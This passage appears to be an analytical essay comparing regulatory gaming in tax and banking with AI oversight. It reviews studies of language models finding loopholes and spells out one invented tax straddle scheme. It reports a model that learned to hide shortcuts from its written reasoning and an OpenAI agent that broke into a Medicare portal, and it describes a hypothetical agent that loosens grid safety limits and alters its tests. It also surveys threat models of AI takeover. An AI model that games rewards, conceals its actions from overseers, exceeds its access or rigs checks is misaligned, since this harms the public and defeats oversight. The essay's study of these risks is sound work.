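The two sides disagree about which kind of gaming to worry about. In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, Bowman (2026), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported the package, arguing that overly strict requirements on low-risk lending had pushed business into less regulated companies without making banks much safer. The package also stops banks from using their own models to set capital for credit risk, which removes the opportunity that German banks had exploited. Bowman pointed out that this change makes American requirements stricter than the international standard.

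Her predecessor in that job, Michael Barr, voted against the package. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, put the total reduction for the largest banks at $60 billion, or 6%, including an earlier cut in the leverage requirement. Supporters of that cut had said it would have little effect because the risk-based rules were strong, but the Fed was now proposing to weaken those rules too.

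Barr also objected that the package leaves banks room to game the rules on trading risk. The international standard lets banks use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold against this risk, but sets a floor based on a standard formula. The American proposal drops the floor and makes the formula a cap. If the formula gives $10 of capital, a bank whose model gives $5 holds $5, and a bank whose model gives $12 holds $10. A bank can therefore hold less capital by using a model that understates its risk.

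Another dispute concerns short-term borrowing of the kind that financed the conduits. The Fed had expected this borrowing to account for 20% of one of the scores it uses to set the surcharge, but the share was about 30%. The proposal would reduce the share to 20%. Barr thinks the higher share shows that the problem was bigger than the Fed thought. He notes that the largest banks' short-term borrowing grew from about 30% of their risk-weighted assets in 2016 to 40% in 2024.

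Some changes in the package are stricter on banks. It bases the surcharge on annual averages, a change Barr supports, which would end the year-end window dressing. Banks with more than $100 billion of assets would have to count losses on bonds they might sell, though still not on those they classify as held to maturity.

The Fed is also changing its stress tests. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed voted 6–1 in September to seek public comment on its models and scenarios every year and to average the results over two years. Banks had complained, with some justice, that they couldn't plan around a secret test. But the Fed had kept parts of its models secret because banks that knew them could choose assets whose risks the models understated. If all banks did this, they would end up holding the same assets.

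The OCC (2026), another federal bank regulator, says capital under the new rules would remain well above its pre-2008 level. Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* reports that the credit rating agency Fitch doesn't expect a sharp drop soon either, but warns that gradual easing in several areas could erode banks' buffers. Barr says the Fed has also cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%.

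### No second 2008, so far

Supporters of the view that rule-gaming is bounded can cite considerable evidence. The banking system came close to collapse in 2008, but the United States and Britain have not had a similar crisis in the 18 years since, despite a pandemic and the fastest rise in interest rates in four decades. The failures of 2023 cost the American deposit insurance fund roughly $40 billion, which other banks are covering through payments to the fund. After 2008 the authorities closed most of the gaps that conduits had used, and conduits have not regained their former size.

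Eighteen years is a short record. By the method behind the rule of three, it is compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 15%. A more serious problem is that the banks had help in the two largest shocks of the period. In March 2020 the Fed lent to banks so that they could buy assets from money market funds, as it had in 2008, and it supported many other markets. In March 2023 the government protected all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, including those far above the insurance limit, and the Fed offered other banks loans against bonds at face value, even though the bonds' prices had fallen.

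The 2008 rescue depended on the Fed's power to create money, emergency lending powers that Congress had granted in the 1930s, and governments' ability to borrow huge sums while their economies were shrinking. The capital rules supplied none of this money. Banks could game the capital ratio by rearranging their balance sheets, but this couldn't use up the state's ability to borrow. In Ireland, though, the banks' losses were almost too large for the state to cover by borrowing.

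If Kane is right that lenders stop worrying about banks they expect the government to save, rescues also weaken the capital rules. Congress tried to limit this in 2010 by barring the Fed from using its emergency powers to save a single failing company. In an emergency, the Fed can still lend to a whole group of firms with the Treasury's approval, but in normal times it can lend only to banks. In a 2023 interview cited by Federal Reserve History, Ben Bernanke, who ran the Fed in 2008, called this restriction a structural flaw. The more lending moves to companies outside the banking system, the more the next rescue will depend on officials being willing and able to improvise.

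## Experiments that set AI systems against rules

Researchers studying an AI model that games rules can record every strategy it tries, close each loophole as soon as it appears, and repeat the experiment with a different penalty. Nobody can rerun tax history this way to see what shelter promoters would have sold if the 1976 at-risk rule had been broader.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, set a model against 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two are based on real rules, such as those on American drug patents, insider trading, bankruptcy and federal purchasing. In each case, people had found loopholes that the authorities later closed. Liu and colleagues removed the fixes and tested whether the model would rediscover the loopholes. Another 20 systems are invented, with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move the same loopholes into fictional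 worlds such as a magical academy.

### How the simulation works

Each round has five steps:

1. The model reads the rules, its role and a list of what earns and loses points, then writes six strategies in plain English.
2. A second AI model acts as the simulator. It translates each strategy into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and adds up the points.
3. A strategy that breaks one of the added rules earns no reward. The others earn a reward based on their rank among the six, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
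4. Training adjusts the first model so that it writes more strategies like the ones that earned the most.
5. Each successful exploit becomes a new rule, which the model must obey from the next round on.

The model tested was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, and the simulator was Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen was told to get a high score, with no mention of loopholes. It never saw the simulator's list of actions, so it couldn't try every combination. A normal run lasted ten rounds, which gave Qwen 60 attempts at each rule system.

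### What the model rediscovered

On average, the trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the historical fixes. A fix counted as rediscovered if at least one of the model's strategies exploited the weakness that the fix had closed. Most of the strategies (90.85%) matched a real fix.

Liu and colleagues compared training with three methods that used the same number of attempts but left the model itself unchanged.

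| Method | Historical fixes rediscovered | Strategies that matched a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Training with new rules each round | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| All the strategies at once, no training or new rules | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Repeatedly combining the best strategies, no training | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| New rules each round, no training | 42.81% | 79.32% |

Training therefore added less than eight percentage points to what the model could already do in a single batch of attempts. The model had probably read about many of the loopholes. The internet is full of advice about cheap airline tickets, and journalists have written at length about the "Texas two-step", in which a company moves its legal liabilities into a new subsidiary and puts the subsidiary into bankruptcy.

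Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the trained model also found 52% of the planted loopholes in the fictional worlds. But the untrained model found 61% of them in one batch, so training on those worlds gave no advantage. A model trained on the real regulations beat models trained directly on the fictional worlds by more than 15 points, which suggests that it had learned something general about rules. The comparison somewhat favors that model, because it uses the best of several saved versions of it.

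The results also depend on what counts as a match. In the airline system, the model had to find the cheapest way to reach a destination. One of its strategies used hidden-city tickets, where a traveler buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the stopover, like the train passenger with a ticket from Mortlake to Ash. The strategy also recommended taking only hand luggage and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off unusual bookings. An AI judge matched this one-paragraph strategy to nine of the ten later amendments. Liu and colleagues count even its advice to compare fuel surcharges as an attack on a gap in auditing, which seems generous.

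To check the judge, two human annotators reviewed 100 of its decisions and agreed with each other on 83. After a third person settled the disagreements, the judge's verdict matched the human one in 93 cases. The judge is therefore about as reliable as one could expect, but the question it answers is fairly loose.

More surprisingly, in the drug patent system the model found loopholes in roughly the order in which the authorities had dealt with them. A brand-name drug maker that sues a generic competitor over a patent can get an automatic 30-month delay before regulators approve the generic. Companies used additional patents to get several delays in a row, until Congress limited them to one in 2003. The model found this loophole first. It then found deals in which the brand-name company pays its competitor to wait, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. Later it found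 tricks that Congress has debated but not banned, such as switching patients to a slightly different version of a drug. This is only one case, though, and the model had almost certainly read about both reforms.

### Penalties and self-criticism

Larger penalties made little difference. In the social media system, a suspended account carried a penalty of 100 points. Liu and colleagues multiplied penalties like this by up to 20, raising this one to 2,000 points. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still recovered most of the historical ones. A likely reason is that the penalties applied to outcomes such as suspension, so a strategy that avoided suspension also avoided the penalty, whatever its size. Chirelstein and Zelenak made a similar objection to the American penalties of 2004.

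Changing the training did slightly more. Liu and colleagues tried four kinds of change on three of the regulations, where the model normally rediscovered 70% of the fixes. The most effective was making the model's writing less random, which lowered the figure to 57%. The model found fewer loopholes mainly because it tried fewer different things.

When the researchers asked the model whether its own strategies were exploitative, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found. It flagged strategies that raised an obvious legal or ethical problem, but often missed those that relied on an ambiguous procedure or on the way two institutions interacted. Its refusals also depended on how the request was worded. It often refused when the researchers bluntly told it to hack the system, but almost never when they told it to pursue a high score, even though that instruction led it to the same kinds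 of strategy.

### One hundred rounds of patching

Ten rounds are too few to show whether patching eventually works, so Liu and colleagues extended the runs to 100 rounds for five of the real rule systems. The table numbers the rounds from zero.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Rules added | Round with the best score | Historical fixes rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
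| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Federal purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |

Three of the five systems reached their best score in the first 13 rounds, and none improved on its best score after round 50. Yet the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. The five runs produced 219 loopholes and 198 new rules.

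If points stand for the money lost to gaming, this result favors the bounded reading. New schemes kept arriving, but the losses stopped growing and in most systems fell, roughly as the steady-loss formula predicts for a fast overseer. This overseer was extremely fast, since it saw every strategy in full and closed each successful one before the next round. HMRC's quickest response in 2012, by contrast, came eight days after it learned of the scheme. If the overseer had needed ten rounds to close a loophole, several would have been open at once and the losses would have been higher, although a model with a working loophole has less reason to look for another.

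Liu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They found that later strategies often kept the mechanism of an earlier exploit while adopting the language of the rules against it. This happened in the drug patent and credit card systems, where many of the new rules banned the visible form of a trick but left the incentive behind it. As a result, some loopholes that looked closed were still partly open and had become harder to recognize. Liu and colleagues conclude that gaming and patching do not settle into a stable state.

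Their observation is compatible with the falling scores. A disguised exploit that earns a tenth as much as the original is a much smaller problem, if the simulator measures its effects correctly. But the simulator counts only the consequences its designers wrote into it, so a strategy might score badly and still do harm they didn't think of.

In the last round, none of the six strategies got past the rules in four of the systems, and only one did in the airline system. The rules may have stopped the gaming, but the airline system had 54 new rules by then, and they may have blocked ordinary travel plans too. The simulation includes no honest travelers, so it can't distinguish rules that stop gaming from rules that stop nearly everything. Legislators do have to consider the effect of their rules on honest people. Banning partnerships in 1969 would have ended most partnership shelters, but it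 would also have ended legitimate partnerships.

### An unusual overseer

The overseer in this experiment was fast, but its rules were the kind that worked worst in tax history. An AI model wrote each rule in response to a single exploit, much as Congress extended the at-risk rule to one type of investment after another. The experiment didn't test any rule as broad as the passive-loss rule, though Liu and colleagues themselves recommend rules that target the mechanism of an exploit. The 100-round runs are therefore good evidence that narrow patches don't exhaust the supply of loopholes, but only weak evidence about broader rules.

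The overseer also had no human reviewers and didn't monitor what happened after anyone used a strategy. It had nothing like the independent bank reports that made evasion difficult in Denmark, though these would have helped little because the simulated gamer hid nothing. Liu and colleagues warn that their negative results apply only to the defenses they tested.

A run also cannot produce a financial crisis like that of 2008. It has one player and a fixed scoring system, so losses can't spread from one institution to another, and 100 uneventful rounds provide no evidence about the risk of ruinous failure.

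Four smaller open models rediscovered 46% to 52% of the historical fixes, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. Liu and colleagues did not train any of the strongest commercial models this way, however. Those models would probably find more loopholes, but they may also be better behaved. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is encouraging, but cheating usually means failing to do the task as intended, whereas the task in Liu and colleagues' simulation was to score points, and exploiting the rules was a way of doing it well.

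### A new tax scheme from an AI model

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, used real American tax law rather than simulated points and had a human expert grade the results. They first reconstructed 36 known tax strategies, 29 of them from the IRS's list of abusive transactions. Each reconstruction took an expert at least nine hours, because the public descriptions omit details that a taxpayer would need to copy the strategy.

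They then gave two models from 2024 the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked each model to devise a strategy. The expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of o1-preview's working strategies appeared to be entirely new. With invented numbers, it goes like this:

1. A taxpayer owns 90% of a common trust fund, a type of investment pool run by a bank. Other investors own the remaining 10%.
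2. The fund buys a *straddle*, a pair of bets in which one gains whatever the other loses. Prices move, and one bet is now down $10 million while the other is up $10 million.
3. The fund closes the losing bet. The taxpayer's share of the loss is $9 million.
4. The other investors put in enough money to raise their share of the fund to 90%.
5. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet. The taxpayer's share of the gain is only $1 million.

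The taxpayer reports a net loss of $8 million, although the two bets canceled out. Congress had restricted such offsetting bets, called straddles, because people took the loss in one year and put off the gain until the next. Here the fund closes both bets in the same year, which avoids the restriction. The other investors have to report most of the gain, so the scheme works best if they pay little or no tax. Merrill Lynch gave a Dutch bank the same role in Colgate's partnership in 1989. Like most new schemes, this one combines familiar parts.

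Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier description of the scheme. A tax adviser may have had the same idea in private, and a judge might reject it for lack of economic substance. Still, a model without special training in tax work did something that normally takes expensive specialists much effort.

The models were worse at recognizing schemes that fail. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 known strategies so that the strategy no longer worked. They then asked newer models whether each altered strategy was at least arguable, which is roughly the standard a taxpayer must meet to avoid some penalties, and the correct answer was always no.

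| Model | Failed strategies it accepted as arguable |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 12 of 36 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | 14 of 36 |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 of 36 |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 | 31 of 36 |

When the researchers instead asked whether each strategy was correct, the first three models rejected all 36, but the researchers had revised the altered steps until those models got every one right. The models also graded some of the 72 strategies that the two older models had devised, and their grades agreed poorly with the expert's.

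Poor checking is a problem for a tax authority that wants to use AI to find schemes before promoters do. Suppose a model produces 1,000 schemes, of which 250 work, about the proportion in this study. If a second model approves all of those and a third of the rest, the authority's experts receive 500 schemes and have to work out which half are useless. A promoter has the same problem but can stop after finding one good scheme. He may not need a good one, since some clients will buy a scheme that is only arguable and hope that nobody audits them.

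The models in the study are now old, and current ones would probably be better at both inventing schemes and checking them. How the two skills compare matters more to an overseer than either success rate, and that may have changed since the study.

### An AI planner against an AI auditor

In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the gamer learned from experience while the overseer followed the same procedure every round. In Bhattacharya's (2025) master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, both sides could adapt. An AI tax planner proposed transactions that would reduce tax without attracting suspicion, while an AI auditor wrote patterns for detecting avoidance.

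The thesis concerns a known tax avoidance scheme called iBOB (Installment Bogus Optional Basis). The taxpayer uses deals between partnerships he controls to raise the recorded cost of an asset, so that he appears to make little profit when he sells it. The planner consistently found iBOB transactions, and some of its versions were more effective than the known ones. The auditor's patterns became more precise in response. The simulation oscillated between avoidance and enforcement, without either side winning permanently.

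This kind of oscillation can arise whenever an auditor has limited attention. If the auditor concentrates on one pattern, others become safer, and when the auditor turns to those, the first becomes attractive again. Kane's claim that there is no stationary equilibrium describes this well. But a loss that swings between a high and a low level is still bounded, as long as the high points don't keep rising. The planner's improved versions of iBOB are a reason to worry that they might. A simulation of one family of schemes can't show how high real losses would go.

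The idea is older than today's AI models. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) evolved tax schemes and audit rules against each other through a process loosely modeled on natural selection. The aim was to warn tax authorities which scheme would probably follow the one they were about to close. A 2014 MIT thesis, *Simulating tax evasion using agent based modelling And evolutionary search*, used a similar search to recover two tax schemes, iBOB and Son of BOSS. Both were known by then, so the model of transactions could include everything the search needed. Predicting an unknown scheme is much harder, because nobody knows in advance which transactions to include.

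### Finding loopholes for legislators

Unlike auditors, legislators can test a law before anyone uses it. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, built a prototype for this purpose and tried it on the double Irish, combined with a Dutch company that passed the money along.

Researchers translated a selection of American, Irish, Dutch, Bermudian and EU rules into computer code and invented a company with a valuable patent. The company earns $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. A program then generated many ways to arrange the company's subsidiaries and calculated the after-tax profit for each.

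Every complete plan has the same sales, so a well-designed tax system should leave the company with about the same profit under each plan. But when Fratrič and colleagues ranked the plans by profit, they found that profit jumped sharply from one group of plans to the next. They then counted the laws each group relied on. Two Dutch provisions appeared about three times per plan in the most profitable group, but less than once per plan in the others.

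The counts pointed to the Dutch part of the scheme but were not enough to identify the Irish part, so a second program searched for the structure that the most profitable plans shared. In the structure it found, an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to companies elsewhere. Multinationals used essentially this scheme for about twenty years.

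The test was easier than a real search would be, because Fratrič and colleagues knew the answer and had included the laws that the scheme depends on. The language models they tried were also unreliable at turning legal rules into code, so people have to do much of that work, and a tax code with thousands of provisions would require an enormous amount of it. Liu and colleagues propose the simpler approach of training a model against a draft law and having experts examine the loopholes it finds.

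Either method could greatly shorten the lag, since a loophole that legislators close before a law takes effect costs nothing. But the same tools can help promoters. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their reconstructed strategies to IRS researchers and published only five, partly for this reason. Early warning also helps only if the people who can close a loophole want to. The double Irish was widely known for years before Ireland acted.

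The legislators' program and Liu and colleagues' overseer could both read every plan in full. Real promoters hide their plans when openness becomes costly, as some British promoters did after disclosure began to trigger immediate tax bills. Training can also make an AI model less open. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, Google, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Terms related to such shortcuts then became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

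## Whether the record supports optimism about overseeing AI

Many people find the history of tax and bank regulation reassuring about AI. Written out in full, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. For about a century, overseers in tax and banking have faced people who knew the rules better than they did.
2. Those people kept finding ways around the rules, but the losses stayed small enough to bear or, as in 2008, to recover from.
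3. Audits, courts, outside data and new laws kept the losses down, even though the overseers were no cleverer than the gamers.
4. The same methods will work on AI systems that optimize better than their overseers.

Therefore, gaming by AI systems will also cause losses that society can bear.

History supports the first three steps fairly well, though the 2008 financial crisis is a large exception. The last step is a prediction, and the record supports it only if AI systems resemble bankers and tax advisers in the ways that limited the damage.

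### Companies as a precedent

The broadest version of this argument comes from the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She took the standard case for expecting AI to destroy humanity and replaced "AI systems" with "corporations". Companies pursue goals that differ from what people in general want, and a large company can do things far beyond any individual's ability. If the standard case were sound, companies should be on their way to taking control of the future. They cause real problems, but hardly anyone expects them to end the human race, so Grace thinks the argument "proves too much".

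Grace anticipates the reply that companies are different, because they consist of people who can restrain them, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough to take over. She answers that the argument about AI then has to include those differences. This is fair, but optimists also need to explain what has kept companies under control and check that it applies to AI. Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though not an overwhelmingly likely outcome.

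Companies are also limited by the abilities of their staff and committees in a way that AI systems may not be. Developers intend to keep making AI more capable, and competition pushes them to. If one political party uses an AI system to place its election advertisements, for example, the other will want a better one. Proof that people could control an AI system about as capable as a large bank would therefore be weak evidence that they could control its successors. But overseers would also be improving, so a lot depends on which side improves faster.

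### Are cleverer agents worse for their employers?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) draws on a long line of economic research into what happens when a *principal*, such as a business owner, hires an *agent*, such as a manager, whom she can't fully observe. The agent may earn more than he would if she could see everything, and the extra is called his *agency rent*. Hanson expects the losses from waste and agency rents to grow roughly in proportion to what agents produce. He knows of nothing in this large literature to suggest that smarter agents are worse for their principals. Its models typically assume that agents reason perfectly, and the rents are still modest.

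For example, an owner hires a manager for a project that is worth $100 if it succeeds. It succeeds 80% of the time if he works hard, which costs him $10 in effort, and 40% of the time if he doesn't. She can't see how hard he works, so she offers a $25 bonus for success. Hard work raises his expected bonus from $10 to $20, just enough to cover the effort. He ends up $10 ahead, which is his agency rent, and she expects to keep $60 instead of the $40 she would get without a bonus. These amounts don't depend on how intelligent the manager is.

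They would change if he could do something the owner hadn't thought of. Suppose he can spend $5 to make any project look like a success. He now gains $20 by faking and only $10 by working, so he fakes. The owner pays the $25 bonus for a project that succeeds 40% of the time and expects to keep $15, much less than if she had never offered it.

Most economic models assume that the agent reasons perfectly but chooses from a fixed list of actions that the principal also knows. Very few have a principal who reasons less well than the agent, and most assume that a court will enforce the contract. The models therefore can't settle whether a clever AI system would find a disastrous action that its overseers had missed. An agent also doesn't need large rents to cause a disaster. A bodyguard could save his ordinary wages, buy a gun and shoot his employer, and no model of his pay would predict it.

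Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers, and suspects that the child is better off with capable ones. That must be right most of the time. But Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle Richard, the official protector of the realm, took his throne, and a less capable uncle might have failed. Relatives and ministers overthrew plenty of adult kings too, so a fair test would compare how often child and adult monarchs lost their thrones this way.

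Hanson puts the burden of proof on people who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied. That is reasonable for ordinary work, and researchers now apply principal-agent theory to AI. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses it together with the law of agency to identify the problems that AI agents create. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, consider an AI system that assigns tasks to others. Those systems have information that the supervisor lacks, which is harmless as long as they share its aims and report truthfully. The theory is good at describing where losses come from, but it doesn't put an upper limit on them.

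### Repairs that become too hard

Hanson was answering Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described a gradual kind of failure. Christiano argues that AI makes it much easier to pursue whatever people can measure quickly. He predicts that companies will deliver profits increasingly by manipulating their customers, and that police forces will reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security. For a while, people will notice and fix the measures, much as Congress fixed the rules on tax shelters. Eventually the fixes will become too complicated for human reasoning, so people will have AI systems make them too, and will judge the results by another measure.

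Kane's regulators are always behind as well, but they can understand a scheme once they find it. Colgate's partnership with Merrill Lynch was intricate, yet an appeals court followed it. Investigators eventually understood every well-known tax shelter, though partly because a shelter they never understood wouldn't be well known.

An optimist can reply that people have been optimizing proxies harder and harder since the Industrial Revolution, and that life has improved enormously. But the benefits of optimizing harder could rise for a long time and then fall, as the benefits of many medicines do when the dose increases.

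Schneier (2021), in *The Coming AI Hackers*, is more worried about speed and volume. He argues that automation can turn a familiar activity into a different one, as high-frequency trading did with the stock market. US tax statutes run to about 2,600 pages, and regulations and rulings bring the total to about 70,000. No adviser can check how all of it interacts, but an AI system might be able to. In his earlier essay, he asked whether such a system would find dozens of loopholes or millions.

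Legislators are slow even when nobody opposes them. A drafting error in the 2017 tax law gave some families of dead soldiers unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone acknowledged the mistake, but Congress took two years to correct it, in December 2019. Schneier wrote incorrectly in 2021 that the error remained.

The number of loopholes overstates the danger. A million loopholes won't cost the government a million times as much as one, since a company can avoid each dollar of tax only once. Liu and colleagues' model kept finding new loopholes for 100 rounds, but its best scores all came in the first half. Cheap AI advice might do more damage by bringing existing schemes to millions of people who can't afford a tax lawyer.

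### A theorem about capable optimizers

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give mathematical reasons to expect benefits that rise and then collapse. In their model, a designer gives an AI system a goal that depends only on outcomes, and the goal is an imperfect copy of what the designer wants. The system learns how the world works and takes whatever actions best achieve that goal. Under the theorem's conditions, it avoids catastrophe only if the designer has supplied enough information about what she wants:

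information needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking the outcome for which this chance is highest. D depends on two other numbers:

- v is the value below which a result counts as catastrophic, on a scale where the best outcome scores 1.
- b is roughly how well things go when a capable system pursues a goal unrelated to what people want. (Strictly, it is the average value plus half the standard deviation.)

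In bits, D = v·log₂(v/b) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b)).

Suppose v is 0.5, b is 0.01 and p is one in a billion. Then D is about 2.3 bits, and the designer must supply at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That does not seem prohibitive, since it is less than half of what fits on a music CD.

Marklund and colleagues get a much larger figure because they treat each outcome as a whole history of future events, which might take terabytes to describe. If safe histories are rare enough, b is almost zero and D alone is trillions of bits. The designer also needs alternatives, perhaps millions or billions, in case the first safe history proves impossible.

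The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome is independent of the value of any other, but two futures that differ by one misspelled email are about equally good. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the result to groups of equally good outcomes. If "the lights stay on" were one such group, and a capable system could nearly always achieve it, p would be close to 1 and the designer in the example would need only 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping won't help much in practice, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This is the least convincing step, since people often care about broad results that a system can achieve in many ways.

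They also prove that, even if the designer supplies very little information, optimizing some imperfect goal to some moderate degree does better than acting without any knowledge. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

If the theorem describes the real world, human tax advisers may be on the safe side of the peak. We would then see the same record of bounded losses, but could not use it to predict what more capable optimizers would do. But the theorem assumes that the designer fixes the goal in advance, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether constant revision would prevent catastrophe. Tax history consists largely of revision. Neither the theorem nor tax history covers a very capable system whose rules people keep revising, because the theorem assumes fixed rules and the people in the historical record were only moderately capable.

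There is no direct evidence on that case, so the best available test is whether the six conditions mostly responsible for keeping losses down in tax and banking also work for AI.

### Overseers react before losses grow too large

Authorities often took years to close a tax scheme, which was tolerable because most schemes spread slowly. The bank conduits took years to build up but failed within days.

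The best-documented lag in AI so far is three months. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent without the safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get private data from one Australian government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, based on documents the government tabled in parliament.

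| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | June 19 | – |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | September 10 | 29 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | September 19 | 9 |

OpenAI sent its email to an address for tips from the public, and staff first noticed it a day and a half later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

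The delay had little to do with the agent's cleverness, and better procedures could fix much of the problem. OpenAI found the breach by going back over billions of training and evaluation runs, so the evidence was already in its own records. Two organizations then took more than five weeks to pass on the news.

Ninety-two days is fast by the standards of tax enforcement, where some HMRC cases stayed open for two decades. Whether it is fast enough depends on how quickly the harm grows. In 92 days, a scheme that doubles in size every year grows by 19%, while one that doubles every week becomes about 9,000 times larger, unless something else stops it. A single break-in doesn't grow like this, but thousands of copies of an agent could try the same trick on the same afternoon, because software is easy to copy. This condition therefore holds for isolated failures but probably not for ones that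 spread between systems.

### Losses can be recovered

A government that loses tax revenue can raise another tax. The losses of 2008 were much harder to repair, but most states could still borrow.

AI failures vary more. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records or deleted anything. If the agent had copied and published millions of medical histories, nobody could have made them private again.

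Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The utility rewards it for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. Every measure looks good until a catastrophic blackout. The utility could still restore the power and the old limits, at great cost, if its engineers could still operate the grid and change the agent's code.

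In 2008, the rescue came from outside the banks. Recovering from a large AI failure would similarly require people and machines that could work without the failing systems. Both are still plentiful in 2026, but their number falls as organizations hand work over to AI and stop training people to do it. So this condition mostly holds now, but it could weaken without anyone intending it.

### Gamers need the system they game

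Tax advisers want to take a little from the state without ruining it, because their clients' savings would be worthless without courts, contracts and a stable currency. Bankers had even more to lose in 2008, but that did little to restrain them, because many didn't see the danger. VAT fraudsters who planned to vanish within months had no such reason to hold back.

Today's AI systems depend on people for electricity, computers and repairs. Grace adds that an AI system's earnings go to its owners and that people needn't give it legal rights or positions of authority, so intelligence alone might bring it little power. These are good reasons not to expect a sudden takeover by a system only slightly smarter than people.

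Dependence restrains a tax adviser because he cares about what he would lose, but training an AI system to get a high score doesn't necessarily make it care about losing anything. In Christiano's worst case, AI systems that seek influence depend on people at first, and make themselves useful while that is the best way to gain more influence. They stop cooperating once people could no longer recover from a failure.

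One objection is that the most influential AI systems would have the most to lose from a collapse, so they might restrain one another. Banks did this in 1998, when fourteen of them put about $3.6 billion into the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management because they feared the effects of its failure. But the New York Fed had to bring them together, and it failed to arrange a similar rescue for Lehman Brothers in 2008.

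### Gamers are divided, and some defect

Promoters compete, employees hold grudges, and governments pay for information. In 2012 the IRS gave Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker, $104 million for revealing how the Swiss bank helped Americans hide money. Even in Britain, which relied more on compulsory disclosure, an anonymous tip started one of the long investigations into partnership schemes.

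Division protected the public much less in 2008, because rival banks took on the same risks without any agreement between them.

Copies of one AI model may combine both problems. They are likely to react to a situation in the same way without communicating, and they have no separate careers or prison sentences that a prosecutor could use to turn one against another. Models from different companies should be easier to set against each other. Rauba and colleagues cite evidence that AI agents will deceive other agents as well as people. This means a supervising AI system could be deceived, but it also suggests that AI agents won't automatically be loyal to one another.

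People find it hard to cooperate in secret. A modern soldier could defeat many more civilians than a Roman soldier could, but no soldier has become powerful enough to rule a country alone. A coup requires many soldiers to trust one another while they break their oaths, and many coups fail. Nobody knows whether AI systems would find secret cooperation equally hard, so training them to cooperate better could make oversight either easier or harder.

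### The overseer has independent data

This condition made the clearest difference in the tax studies, above all in the Danish audits.

AI developers have some advantages over tax inspectors. They can record everything an agent does on their computers, read its written reasoning and run the same task again. But written reasoning is more like a tax return than a bank's report on a customer, because the system being checked produces it. In the training accident at Google, a penalty for shortcuts taught a model to mention them less often while still taking them.

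Developers' own records are more reliable, provided that someone looks at them and has no reason to hide what they contain. Governments mostly lack even these records. Services Australia began investigating after OpenAI's email, so Australia depended on the company to report its own agent's break-in. OpenAI was more forthcoming than the many Danish taxpayers who did not declare income, but a company with more to lose might not report a break-in. Governments could require developers to give records to an outside inspector or to report serious incidents within days. Until they do, the condition holds much better within a company than between the company and the public.

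### The overseer can change the rules and use force

Congress ended the mass-market tax shelters of the 1980s by changing the law for existing investments as well as new ones. Governments have also imprisoned promoters and closed banks.

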